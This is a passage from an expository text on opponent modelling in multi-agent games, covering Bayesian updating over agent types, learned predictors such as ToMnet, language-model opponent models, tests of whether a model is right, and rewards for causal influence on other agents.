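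$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, the divergence is 0.082 for the fair coin and 0.154 for type 1. Type 1 fits worse because each tail counts heavily against it. The fair coin fits better whenever B's true rate of heads is below about 0.73. More evidence makes A more certain of one type, unless the two fit equally well, but it doesn't make that type more accurate.

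Whether this lowers A's winnings depends on the decision. In matching pennies, A would still play heads, because the small probability it still gives type 1 makes heads look very slightly better. But if each round had an entry fee of 0.2, A would expect to win nothing and refuse to play, even though always showing heads would earn 0.4 a round before the fee. It would then also get no more evidence about B.

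A's list of types may not need to include B's true type if it includes a close approximation. Albrecht and Stone describe a program for a pursuit game on a grid that performed well without having its partners' true types, as long as it had sufficiently similar ones. A can also add a type that learns. In the 100-round record, a type that counts B's moves, starting from one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, gave the whole sequence a probability about 427 times as high as the fair coin did. If all three types had started with equal priors, A would now be 99.8% sure of the counting type and would predict heads with probability 0.70. This counting is Bayesian updating over every possible bias of the coin, with all biases equally likely at the start. Counting can't help if B's moves follow a pattern in time, so A still needs a separate test that can reject the whole list.

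### Predictors trained on many agents

A can get its prior from experience of other agents. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network to acquire a prior in this way. They called it ToMnet, after "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to represent other people's beliefs and desires.

ToMnet trains on many agents, one at a time. It takes in some of an agent's past behaviour, predicts what the agent will do in a new situation, and adjusts its internal weights to reduce its errors. The weights come to encode what the agents have in common, and they stay fixed after training. For a new agent, a component called the character net turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. Another component summarises the current episode so far. A final component uses both summaries and the current situation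 to predict the next action. In Bayesian terms, the weights act as the prior and the numbers computed for a particular agent act as the posterior.

The simplest experiment shows what the network learns. Agents on an 11-by-11 grid could move in four directions or stay where they were, and each chose according to its own fixed probabilities. In one population, almost every agent had a single strong favourite. In another, most agents mixed their actions. A parameter $\alpha$ describes the population, and the best possible prediction after an agent has taken action $b$ on $n_b$ of $n$ occasions is

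$$P(b) = \frac{\alpha + n_b}{5\alpha + n}.$$

This is the counting formula again, with $\alpha$ as the starting count for each of the five actions. Before any observation, every action has probability 0.2. After a single move to the left, the probability of left should rise to 0.96 in the population with strong favourites ($\alpha = 0.01$) but only to 0.25 in the mixed one ($\alpha = 3$). Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate network on 1,000 agents from each population, with up to ten observations of each agent. The networks' predictions came close to the ideal ones, although nobody had given them the formula. Each network had in effect learned the right starting counts. A network predicted less well on a population it hadn't trained on, as a modeller with the wrong prior would.

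In another experiment, the agents collected objects, and a fifth of them were penalised so heavily for moving that they usually went for the nearest one. If an agent went out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek that object again from anywhere. If the agent took the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less confident, because the agent might have chosen it only for being close. The researchers also trained ToMnet on 120 neural-network agents and tested it on 120 new ones. It separated the agents that could see but had no memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one following walls on the left and the other on the right.

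The agents in these experiments were alone on their grids, so none could react to being modelled. ToMnet received every position and move as input. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts the design for teams that cooperate. It averages the summaries of past episodes instead of adding them, so the number of episodes can vary.

A sequence model can do the same job without a separate character net. It predicts each entry in a record from the entries before it. Suppose it trains on records from a population in which half the agents are type 1 and half are type 2 from the coin example, and that its penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The Bayesian prediction minimises the average penalty, and after heads, heads, tails, heads, that prediction is 0.715. The trained model can adapt to a new agent without any change to its weights because the agent's record is in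 its input.

In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) trace a line of work from ToMnet to later systems. One of these uses a pre-trained transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict opponents' actions and then searches ahead using the predictions. They object that most such systems fix in advance what to predict. Predicting the next move is enough in rock-paper-scissors, but a chess player also needs to anticipate later positions. Their own network combines predictions of the opponent's actions and observations, future states and the modeller's own rewards, and learns how much weight to give each. It matched or beat earlier methods in tests that included a simple form of poker and simulated football. As is usual, they drew the training and test opponents from fixed sets of unchanging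 policies, so good results don't show that a predictor can follow an opponent that is itself learning.

### A language model that builds an explicit model

A can also put the record of play in a large language model's prompt and ask what B will do next. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SOM* that this conflates working out how B decides with predicting B's next move. Their program builds a graph of B's decision process, with arrows leading from what A observes, through hypothetical intermediate steps such as B's beliefs, to B's action.

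After each round, the language model writes an explanation of what the opponent just did. The program extracts the intermediate steps from the explanation, merges those with the same meaning, and keeps the most common ones. To make a prediction, the language model works through the resulting graph one step at a time. It consults stored examples of reasoning about the same opponent, all of which led to correct predictions.

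Cao and colleagues tested their program in several games, including one where players choose numbers from 1 to 100 and the number closest to 80% of the average wins. All the methods tested in this game used GPT-4o and had five practice episodes, and the rival methods received the records of these episodes in their prompts. Cao and colleagues' program had an average win rate of 0.53 across seven kinds of opponent. The best rival, a method of reasoning in levels about what the other players think, averaged 0.45, and the language model with no special method averaged 0.08.

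Cao and colleagues also added the parts of the program one at a time:

| Version | Prediction deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With arrows directly from observations to action | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With rarely used steps removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With stored examples (full program) | 25.3% | 0.61 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first, very simple graph. The intermediate steps improved accuracy by only 3.3 points but produced most of the gain in wins. Because whoever is closest wins the game, a small improvement in prediction may lead to many more wins.

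Another program could also use the finished model. LLaMA-3-8B, a much smaller language model, had a deviation of 76.1% and a win rate of 0.07 against the same opponent when it reasoned step by step. With the graph and examples that GPT-4o had built, its deviation fell to 45.8% and its win rate rose to 0.31.

These results cover a narrow range of opponents, since all were language models prompted in various ways. Some of the leads were also small compared with the variation between runs. Against opponents that reflect on their past mistakes, for example, the program's win rate was 0.47, give or take 0.08, and its best rival's was 0.45. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows are dependencies inferred from observation and that nobody has verified them as causes. The stored examples have a similar weakness, because a correct prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was correct.

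### Agents that change

If B's policy can change, A has to decide how much of B's past behaviour to use. A longer history makes A's estimates less noisy but slower to reflect a change.

Suppose B plays heads 30% of the time for a long time and then switches to 70%. With a discount factor $\delta$, A's estimate is about as accurate as one based on $(1+\delta)/(1-\delta)$ equally weighted observations, which is 19 for $\delta = 0.9$ and 199 for $\delta = 0.99$. In matching pennies, A's best response changes when its estimate crosses one half.

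| Memory | Typical error while B is steady | Rounds until the average estimate crosses one half after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0.9$ | 0.105 | 7 |
| $\delta = 0.99$ | 0.032 | 69 |
| Plain counting, after 1,000 rounds | 0.014 | 1,000 |

Plain counting reacts worst because each new observation changes the estimate less than the one before. In round $t$, the estimate moves by $1/t$ of the latest error. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the standard conditions on such step sizes: their sum must be infinite, so that a learner can recover from a bad start, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the estimate eventually settles. Counting meets both conditions. Discounting always moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the error, so it fails the second. Its estimate never settles, but it can still follow changes in B's behaviour after a million rounds.

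Whether a short memory ($\delta = 0.9$) or a long one ($\delta = 0.99$) is better for A depends on how often B changes and how much A can gain or lose in each round. While B is at 70% or 30%, A gains 0.4 a round on average if its estimate is on the right side of one half and loses 0.4 if it isn't. With the short memory, chance alone puts the estimate on the wrong side in three or four rounds out of a hundred, which lowers A's total by about 3 points per hundred rounds. With the long memory this almost never happens, but after each change in B's play the estimate stays on the wrong side for about 62 rounds longer than with the short memory, which lowers A's total by about 50 points. The short memory is better if B changes more often than roughly once in 1,700 rounds. If B instead alternated between 55% and 45%, chance would put the short memory's estimate on the wrong side in about a third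 of all rounds, and the long memory would be better unless B changed more often than about once in 250 rounds.

A usually doesn't know how often B will change. It can predict with several memory lengths at once and treat each as a type, giving more weight to those that assigned higher probabilities to what B did. But a long memory that has predicted well for a thousand rounds builds up an enormous lead, so A has to discount its older scores as well.

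Updating over types has the same problem. Suppose B plays like type 1 for 100 rounds, showing 90 heads, and then starts tossing a fair coin. The odds on type 1 are now so high that A needs about 72 more rounds on average to consider the two types equally likely. A can prevent this by assuming that B has a chance of, say, 1% of switching type before each round. This keeps the probability of type 1 at the start of each round from rising above 99%, so A needs only about nine rounds. The drawback is that A can never be completely sure of B's type, even if B never changes.

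How a trained predictor stores the past affects whether it can track changes in behaviour. ToMnet adds up its summaries of past episodes, so an agent that was aggressive and became peaceful produces the same total as one that did the reverse. A sequence model keeps the order and can learn to give recent behaviour more weight if its training included agents that changed. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues mention systems built for repeated encounters with the same changing opponent, including one that uses past episodes to estimate the opponent's strategy in the next. Each of these methods assumes something about how B changes. Albrecht and Stone list changing behaviour among the field's open problems because there is essentially no limit to what another agent may do in the future.

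## Checking whether the model is right

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) points out that posterior probabilities "are no measure of truth". In the earlier coin example, A saw 70 heads in 100 rounds and became more than 99.9% sure that B was tossing a fair coin. Yet a fair coin gives 70 or more heads in only about one in 25,000 runs of 100 tosses. The fair coin had a high posterior because the only other type on A's list fitted even worse.

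A good fit to the history doesn't show that a model is correct, because A can always improve the fit by adding detail. A model that sorts B's moves by the previous ten rounds will match almost any record, because few ten-round sequences occur twice. A can avoid this by scoring only predictions made before B acted. But A still needs to know what score to expect, since even a correct model of a fair coin gives wrong predictions half the time.

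Success also doesn't show that a model is correct. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* gives an example in which B alternates between left and right, starting with left, and A's task is to choose the same side as B once. A's list has two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Both types give wrong predictions about half the time, but both correctly predict right on the second move, so A succeeds by then whichever it believes. If A's list instead has only a type that alternates starting with right, A chooses the wrong side every time and never succeeds.

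### The behavioural hypothesis test

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, describe a way to test a model without comparing it with alternatives. The model can be any candidate policy for B, or the average of a list of types weighted by their posterior probabilities, which lets A test the list as a whole.

In their example, B has three possible actions. The last column below shows one of their scores, which is the probability the model gave to B's action divided by the highest probability it gave to any action.

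| Round | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | B's action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

A can't dismiss the model outright, because the model gave some probability to everything B did. But B's average score is 0.47, while a correct model would give an expected average of 0.81. Going through every possible sequence of five actions shows that a correct model would produce an average of 0.47 or less about once in 300 tries.

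In a long interaction there are too many sequences to go through, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm samples them. After each round, A does the following:

1. Add B's latest action to a list of B's real actions.
2. Sample an action from the model's prediction for the same round, and add it to a comparison list of what B might have done if the model were right.
3. Sample $N$ more actions in the same way, and add one to each of $N$ further simulated lists.
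4. Score the real list and the comparison list, and calculate the average difference between them,

$$T = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\left[z(a^{\tau}) - z(\hat{a}^{\tau})\right],$$

where $z(a^{\tau})$ is the score of B's first $\tau$ real actions and $z(\hat{a}^{\tau})$ is the score of the first $\tau$ actions on the comparison list.

5. Calculate the same difference for each of the $N$ simulated lists. This shows how much $T$ would vary by chance if the model were right.
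6. Fit a curve to these $N$ differences. Divide the height of the curve at the real $T$ by its height at the peak, and reject the model if the result is below a threshold such as 0.01.

The ratio in the last step replaces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if the model is correct. The ratio is easier to compute, and at the same threshold it requires somewhat stronger evidence to reject the model. On a bell curve, it falls to 0.01 about three standard deviations from the peak, where the p-value would be about 0.002. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show that the distribution of $T$ approaches a bell curve over many rounds but can be lopsided early on, so they fit a curve that can be lopsided too.

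A single score can miss an obvious error. If the model is a fair coin, the score in the table is always 1, since heads and tails are equally probable, so it could never reveal the mistake in the 70-heads example. Another score measures the overlap between the mix of actions B actually chose and the average mix the model predicted. For 70 heads, the overlap with a fair coin is 0.8, whereas a coin that really was fair would average about 0.96 over 100 tosses. The algorithm can therefore combine several scores by averaging their differences.

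### What the test can and can't detect

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the algorithm on agents that chose actions with new random probabilities in every round and ignored the other agent's actions. They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, half with the correct model and half with a wrong one. With most combinations of scores, the algorithm made the right decision in close to 100% of rounds, whether there were 2, 10 or 20 actions. Used alone, the overlap score was very bad at rejecting wrong models, because all these random agents choose each action about equally often over many rounds. Fifty simulated lists were enough, and ten still gave an average accuracy of 90%.

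The algorithm did less well with agents that react to each other. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested it on 78 games with two actions per player. The agents were decision trees, neural networks, and players that try to lead or follow an agreed sequence of moves. The algorithm usually kept correct models but was inconsistent at rejecting wrong ones. As with tit-for-tat and the B that ignored A, A can't tell from the history that a model is wrong if it is wrong only about responses A has never tested.

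Accuracy improved significantly, especially with decision trees, when the testing agent acted at random and so saw more of the other agent's responses. With neural networks, accuracy stayed fairly low, partly because some wrong models gave almost the same probabilities as the right one. Errors that small will rarely change A's best response, but errors about untested responses can be large.

If A runs the test every round for thousands of rounds, it will occasionally reject a correct model by chance. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore suggest that A stop relying on the model when the test rejects it persistently, and they treat the p-value as one piece of evidence among others. A can then build a new model or list of types, or fall back on a maximin policy, which has the best worst-case payoff. In matching pennies, that policy is to choose at random. If the list already includes a type that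 learns, A may not need to start again. In the left-right example, such a type would eventually discover the alternation, and A would complete the task.

### Prediction error, choice and payoff

A model can be wrong and still good enough for the decision A has to make, so it helps to measure separately how accurate the predicted probabilities are, how good A's choice is, and how much A earns.

If B's true probability of heads is $q$ and A predicts $\hat{q}$, the squared error is $(\hat{q}-q)^2$. Outside a simulation, nobody knows $q$. The Brier score uses what B actually did instead. It is $(\hat{q}-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if B showed heads and 0 if B showed tails. On average it equals

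$$(\hat{q}-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term comes from the randomness in B's own play and is the same for every model, so A can use Brier scores to compare models without knowing $q$. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

The quality of a choice is its expected regret, meaning the expected payoff of the best available action minus that of the action A chose, both calculated with the true probability. Suppose B shows heads 70% of the time in matching pennies:

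| A's prediction for heads | Squared error | Average Brier score | A's choice | Expected regret | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | heads | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.040 | 0.250 | heads | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.51 | 0.036 | 0.246 | heads | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.044 | 0.254 | tails | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The first three predictions lead to the same average payoff, although two of them are quite inaccurate. The last two are almost equally inaccurate, but one leads to an average gain and the other to an average loss. Actual payoffs are even less informative because they also depend on luck. Always showing heads for 50 rounds earns 20 points on average, but the total typically varies by 6 or 7 points either way.

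### Hide-and-seek with known probabilities

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) made all three measurements on language models playing hide-and-seek. The game is equivalent to matching pennies. The seeker wins a point for choosing the same place as the opponent and loses one otherwise, and the scoring is reversed for the hider. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew the exact probability of every move. Some followed simple rules, such as repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. Others learned, and the more advanced of these also modelled how the other player learns. In live play, the language models mostly played 20 matches of 50 rounds in each condition. To test forecasts, Xie and colleagues mostly used recorded ten-round histories, so that a forecast couldn't affect what happened next.

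The results show that a model can earn better payoffs while still predicting its opponent poorly. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at first lost 13.5 points a match as seeker and 14.4 as hider against an advanced learning opponent. After training on examples of the right choice, it gained 2.3 points as seeker and lost only 1.2 as hider. Another version, trained to state the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing, also improved in both roles. But when Xie and colleagues tested this version's forecasts on six recorded histories, the mean squared error was 0.131, down from 0.168 before training. Always predicting 0.5 would have given a much lower error of 0.052.

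Consistent answers didn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. After one run of reinforcement learning, the model's forecast, stated best action and final choice agreed at least 99% of the time, but its forecasts had an error of 0.117, compared with 0.078 for the constant forecast.

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the opponent's true action probabilities. The prompts gave the opponent's type, its parameters, the variables in its internal state and their starting values, but not the current state or the rules for updating it. On 60 new matches the model's error was 0.0099, against 0.0587 for the constant, so it had learned to forecast well when given this information.

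Without the specification, it had to infer the type of opponent from the history. In one test, removing the specification raised the error from 0.011 to 0.050, and against the advanced opponent the forecasts were worse than the constant in both roles. A second test, on 60 fresh matches, gave almost the same increase, from 0.012 to 0.052. The constant's error varies between sets of matches, so neither 0.050 nor 0.052 should be compared with its error of 0.0587 on the first 60 matches.

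Part of the problem was that the model had always had the specification in training. Xie and colleagues continued the training in two ways, once with the specification in every example and once with it in only half. When they tested both versions without it, the version trained with it in half the examples had an error of 0.034, and the other had an error of 0.049. The version with the lower error was better against the two kinds of opponent that model another learner but worse against the simplest learner. Its average error against the advanced opponent was now below the constant's, but the difference could be due to chance.

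GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, had a similar difficulty. Xie and colleagues asked it to report what the opponent expected it to do, then to forecast the opponent's move and choose its own. In a second condition, they gave it the opponent's true expectation from the simulator. Both conditions covered the same 54 decisions:

| | Own inferred belief | Correct belief supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the forecast | 0.043 | 0.015 |
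| Choices that were the best response | 36 of 54 | 52 of 54 |

Expected regret fell by 0.19 per decision (95% interval 0.11 to 0.27). Correct beliefs also led to much better choices than beliefs taken from other matches, so the content of the belief mattered. GPT-5.4 could therefore use a correct belief, but it was poor at inferring one. In a separate test on 24 matches, its own reports of the opponent's expectation had an error of 0.027, more than twice the 0.013 error of the constant prediction.

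The samples behind these results are small. The 54 decisions came from only six matches, and Xie and colleagues trained each version of Qwen only once, so another run might give different figures. Choosing well with a supplied belief also takes little skill in a game with two actions. A seeking opponent will probably look in the place it expects the model to choose. The forecasting tests can't show how the models would do in live matches, where each choice affects what the opponent does next.

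### From a good estimate to a good choice

A language model can also have the information it needs and still play poorly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu studied this in repeated games with two actions per player. They trained a probe, a simple linear predictor, to estimate the opponent's action probabilities from the internal activity of three open language models. A best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the language model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the three, got only about a third of the way from random choice to the best possible play.

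The probe's estimates may be little more than counts of past moves, since a similar predictor given only the record of the game did almost as well at this task. But the language models still played worse than they would have by counting past moves and best-responding, partly because they tended to choose whichever action was labelled "A". Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap largely disappeared for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

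Some evidence suggests that beliefs do influence choices. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed policies. It became much more likely to defect once its belief had settled on the opponent's true type. The newest frontier models have not yet been tested. Xie and colleagues and Sobotka and colleagues went no further than the GPT-5.4 generation, and later models may be better at inferring beliefs, acting on them, or both.

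### When modelling pays

Even a perfect model doesn't help A if A would do the same thing whatever the model predicted, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) examines what else determines a model's value. In its game, two players compete for food on a grid and can see only a short distance. Petran and Edelkamp compared two learning programs that were the same except that one had a neural network predicting which food the opponent was heading for. The network's predictions were imperfect, so the results measure the benefit of a useful but imperfect model, and a perfect one might help more.

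On a map with seven widely spaced pieces of food, two equally good players would average 3.5 each. The table gives the average number of extra pieces collected by the program with the opponent model, and the standard deviation across three training runs. It covers the settings where training was generally stable.

| Opponent | Thick fog | Thin fog |
|---|---|---|
| Food-seeker that both programs had trained against | 0.64 ± 0.20 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
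| Food-seeker that neither had trained against | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Tracker that heads for food near the program | 0.12 ± 0.39 | 0.02 ± 0.09 |

The advantage against the tracker is too small to distinguish from zero. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that the tracker's goal depends on the program's own position, which is information the program already has. The food-seekers' goals depend on the map, so their movements give the program new information. On a second map, with five pieces of food close together, the model added at most 0.13 pieces against food-seekers wherever the ordinary program had trained well. Losing one piece there matters little because another is nearby.

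To test whether the predictions were responsible for the network's advantage, Petran and Edelkamp blanked them out after training. Against the familiar food-seeker in thick fog, an advantage of 0.64 became a disadvantage of 0.47. The advantage disappeared in five of the six settings in the table. Part of it remained in settings where the ordinary program often failed to learn properly, so the network had also helped there by making training more stable. Blanking an input that a program has learned to use can harm it in other ways, so the drop probably overstates the value of the predictions. The network also had past observations that the ordinary program lacked, which may explain some of the difference.

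A model can also become correct too late, which helps explain the lasting effect of priors mentioned earlier. In experiments from *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, the modeller often identified the opponent's true type within three to five rounds, but by then the opponent had already adapted to the modeller's opening moves.

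## How acting on a prediction changes what the other agent does

B's behaviour shapes A's model, and A's use of the model can then shape B's behaviour. Both effects take time, so the order of events matters. Let $H^A_t$ be everything A has observed before round $t$, and $H^B_t$ everything B has observed. The loop then runs as follows:

1. A fits a model to its history: $M_t = \text{fit}(H^A_t)$.
2. The model returns a prediction of B's move: $\hat{p}_t = M_t(H^A_t)$.
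3. A draws its action from probabilities that depend on the prediction: $a_t \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid \hat{p}_t)$.
4. B adds to its history its own move $b_t$ and whatever it saw of A's action or the results, $o_t$: $H^B_{t+1} = (H^B_t, b_t, o_t)$.
5. B chooses its next move in the light of this longer history: $b_{t+1} \sim \pi_B(\cdot \mid H^B_{t+1})$.
6. A observes $b_{t+1}$, adds it to its own history and fits the model again.

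Xie and colleagues describe their hide-and-seek game as a chain of this kind. The history leads to a forecast, then a best response, an action and a payoff, and the new moves and payoff become part of the history.

Suppose that A and B move at the same moment and A keeps its prediction hidden. B's move $b_t$ depends on $H^B_t$, which contains no trace of $\hat{p}_t$. Changing the prediction by hand therefore leaves B's move in that round as it was:

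$$P(b_t \mid do(\hat{p}_t)) = P(b_t).$$

The prediction can affect B's moves only from $b_{t+1}$ onward, so a prediction made in the last round of a match can't affect B at all. The prediction may still agree closely with $b_t$, because both depend on earlier rounds, as with the forecasts in the private notebook. If B sees A's action before replying, the prediction can affect B's reply in the same round.

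### Setting the prediction by hand

Suppose that B cooperates with probability 0.8 after A cooperates and 0.2 after A defects. A's model reduces B to one of two verdicts, "B reciprocates" or "B does not". A cooperates with probability 0.9 under the first verdict and 0.1 under the second. Now somebody reaches into the model and sets the verdict, whatever the history. The probability that B cooperates in the next round is

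$$\begin{aligned} do(\text{reciprocates}):&\quad 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74, \\ do(\text{does not}):&\quad 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26. \end{aligned}$$

Changing the verdict raises B's chance of cooperating by $(0.9 - 0.1) \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.48$. The first factor is the verdict's effect on A's chance of cooperating, and the second is the effect of A's choice on B's chance.

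If either difference is zero, the verdict has no effect on B. The 0.8 becomes zero if A never acts on its predictions. The 0.6 becomes zero if B can't observe A's action or its results, or if B's policy ignores them, like the B that followed a fixed schedule and only looked like tit-for-tat. Reducing either difference weakens the effect. For example, if B misreads one in ten of A's moves, the effect falls from 0.48 to 0.384.

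B can respond to the results of A's action without seeing the action or knowing that A has a model of B. In the prisoner's dilemma, if B cooperates and receives a payoff of 0, it knows that A defected.

It can be hard to tell whether A acts on its prediction, even when A writes the prediction down first. Xie and colleagues asked language models to state the opponent's strategy, its likely next move and the best reply before choosing. This improved GPT-5.4's result as hider against their advanced opponent by 9 points per 50-round match (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1). It lowered Qwen2.5-32B's result by between 27 and 32 points a match against an opponent that repeats a choice after winning and switches after losing. The request clearly changed how the models played, but Xie and colleagues caution that a reported prediction need not have caused the choice that followed it. To test whether it did,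 an experimenter has to change the prediction and see whether the choice changes.

The link also affects what A learns. If the verdict stays at "does not", A mostly defects and sees B cooperate in 26% of rounds. If it stays at "reciprocates", A sees B cooperate in 74%. B is the same in both cases, but an A that judged B by its overall rate of cooperation would conclude that either verdict was right. With the payoffs used earlier, A averages 1.91 points a round under the wrong verdict, "does not", and 2.39 under the right one. A response model would correct the error, because B's replies to cooperation and to defection differ by the same amount under both verdicts. But under the wrong verdict A cooperates only about ten times in a hundred rounds, so it rarely sees how B replies to cooperation.

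An observer also cannot measure the effect by comparing rounds in which A held different verdicts. Suppose that half of A's partners are like B and the other half cooperate with probability 0.2 whatever A does. A's verdict is right for 80% of each kind. Partners then cooperate 63% of the time when A's verdict is "reciprocates" and 21% of the time when it isn't, a difference of 0.42. If the observer set the verdict at random, the average effect would be only 0.24, because the verdict changes the cooperation rate by 0.48 for half the partners and not at all for the rest. The remaining 0.18 arises because A tends to give the favourable verdict to partners who are more cooperative anyway.

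### Four routes from the prediction to the behaviour

In the examples so far, A's prediction affects B because A acts on it and B responds to that action. The prediction can also affect B through disclosure, when B learns what A expects and takes that into account. B may plan around A's model, choosing its present actions for their effect on A's later predictions. And A may make its prediction by using B's own decision procedure, which ties the prediction to B's choice in a way that some philosophers regard as causal and others don't. Later sections cover these last three cases. The effect of A's actions is the simplest to measure, because an experimenter can vary them and observe B's response.

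### Measuring influence

To measure its influence on B in a particular round, A can ask how B would have acted if A had done something else. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the answer into a number. In the notation used here, the influence of A's action $a$ is

$$c(a) = D\big(P(b \mid a, z) \,\big\|\, P(b \mid z)\big), \qquad P(b \mid z) = \sum_{a'} P(b \mid a', z)\, P(a' \mid z).$$

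$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to measure how badly a type fits B. Here it compares B's probabilities after the action A took with their average over all the actions A might have taken. $z$ stands for the rest of the situation. If there are several other agents, A adds up its influence on each.

Take the B that cooperates with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and suppose that A is equally likely to cooperate or defect. B's average probability of cooperating is then 0.5. If A cooperates, its influence is

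$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.193.$$

By symmetry, the result is the same if A defects. Influence is measured in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. If B always copied A's last move, A's influence would be $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, the highest possible average when B has two actions.

The measured influence depends on how often A cooperates as well as on B's policy. If A cooperates 90% of the time, B's average chance of cooperating is 0.74. A cooperative move then has an influence of only 0.010 nats, because B nearly always sees one, while a defection has an influence of 0.637. The average influence falls to 0.073, although B's policy hasn't changed. If A always cooperates, its measured influence is zero, even though a single defection would lower B's chance of cooperating by 0.6. The measure therefore shows how much the variation in A's actions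 changes what B does, whereas the difference between interventions shows how much A could change it.

It also doesn't measure direction. The value would still be 0.193 if B cooperated with probability 0.2 after cooperation and 0.8 after defection.

The influence, averaged over A's actions, equals the mutual information between A's action and B's, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information alone can't establish that A affects B. The two boilers that start on cold mornings have a mutual information of 0.693 nats, even though neither affects the other. This drops to zero once the temperature is known. For the same reason, $z$ has to include anything that could affect both A's action and B's. Jaques and colleagues fixed both what the other agent could see and the internal state of its memory, because the memory carries information from earlier rounds.

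Outside a simulation, A has to estimate how B would have responded to actions A didn't take. This requires a response model, and any error in the model carries over to the estimate. In the earlier ten rounds, A alternated and B seemed to copy it. If A assumed B was playing tit-for-tat, it would estimate its influence on B at 0.693 nats, but its actual influence would be zero if B was following a fixed schedule.

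### Programs that earn a reward for influence

Jaques and colleagues used the measure to train learning programs. Each program received a weighted sum of its ordinary reward from the game and a reward for influencing the others. The researchers hoped this would help the programs coordinate without the access to one another's rewards that earlier methods had required.

The experiments used two five-player games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and players can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking ruins the orchard. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

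| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning program | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence of actions, calculated from the others' real policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence of messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence of actions, estimated with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

Every version with the influence reward did better than ordinary learning, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The earlier method's scores come from previously published work, and the others come from the best settings Jaques and colleagues found for each method, with five training runs per setting. In the best setting for the third row in Cleanup, the agents that were open to influence also earned a reward for being influenced, so that result can't be attributed to the influencer's reward alone.

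One program in Cleanup shows how influence could help. It moved only when it was going after an apple, so another agent that couldn't see that part of the map could infer from the movement that an apple had appeared. The program had gained influence by making its movements informative. In a simpler test, one agent could free another from a box or keep eating apples. The program with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of runs, and the ordinary program never did.

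In the experiment in the table's fourth row, agents could send one another symbols with no fixed meaning, and they earned a reward for influencing others through them. A listener earns nothing by heeding a useless message, so Jaques and colleagues expected influential messages to be helpful ones. Agents that were influenced more did tend to collect more reward (the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). But these correlations cover runs with different training settings, some of which may have produced better learners that both listened more and collected more. Jaques and colleagues also point out that a sender of unreliable messages loses its influence when the same agents keep meeting, though nothing would prevent it from lying in a single encounter.

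The last row is closest to A's situation. Each agent learned a model that predicted the others' next moves from everyone's current moves and its own view of the map. The agent then estimated its influence on the others by giving the model different actions it could have taken. Because the predictions were less reliable for agents out of sight, it counted only its influence on those it could see.

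Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may be able to influence others uncooperatively, and that the outcome may depend on the game and the weight given to influence in the reward. Later researchers changed what the reward measures. In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent earns a reward for affecting another agent's next state, such as its position, instead of its next action. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) has each agent seek control over its own future states and treats the other agents as a source of interference.

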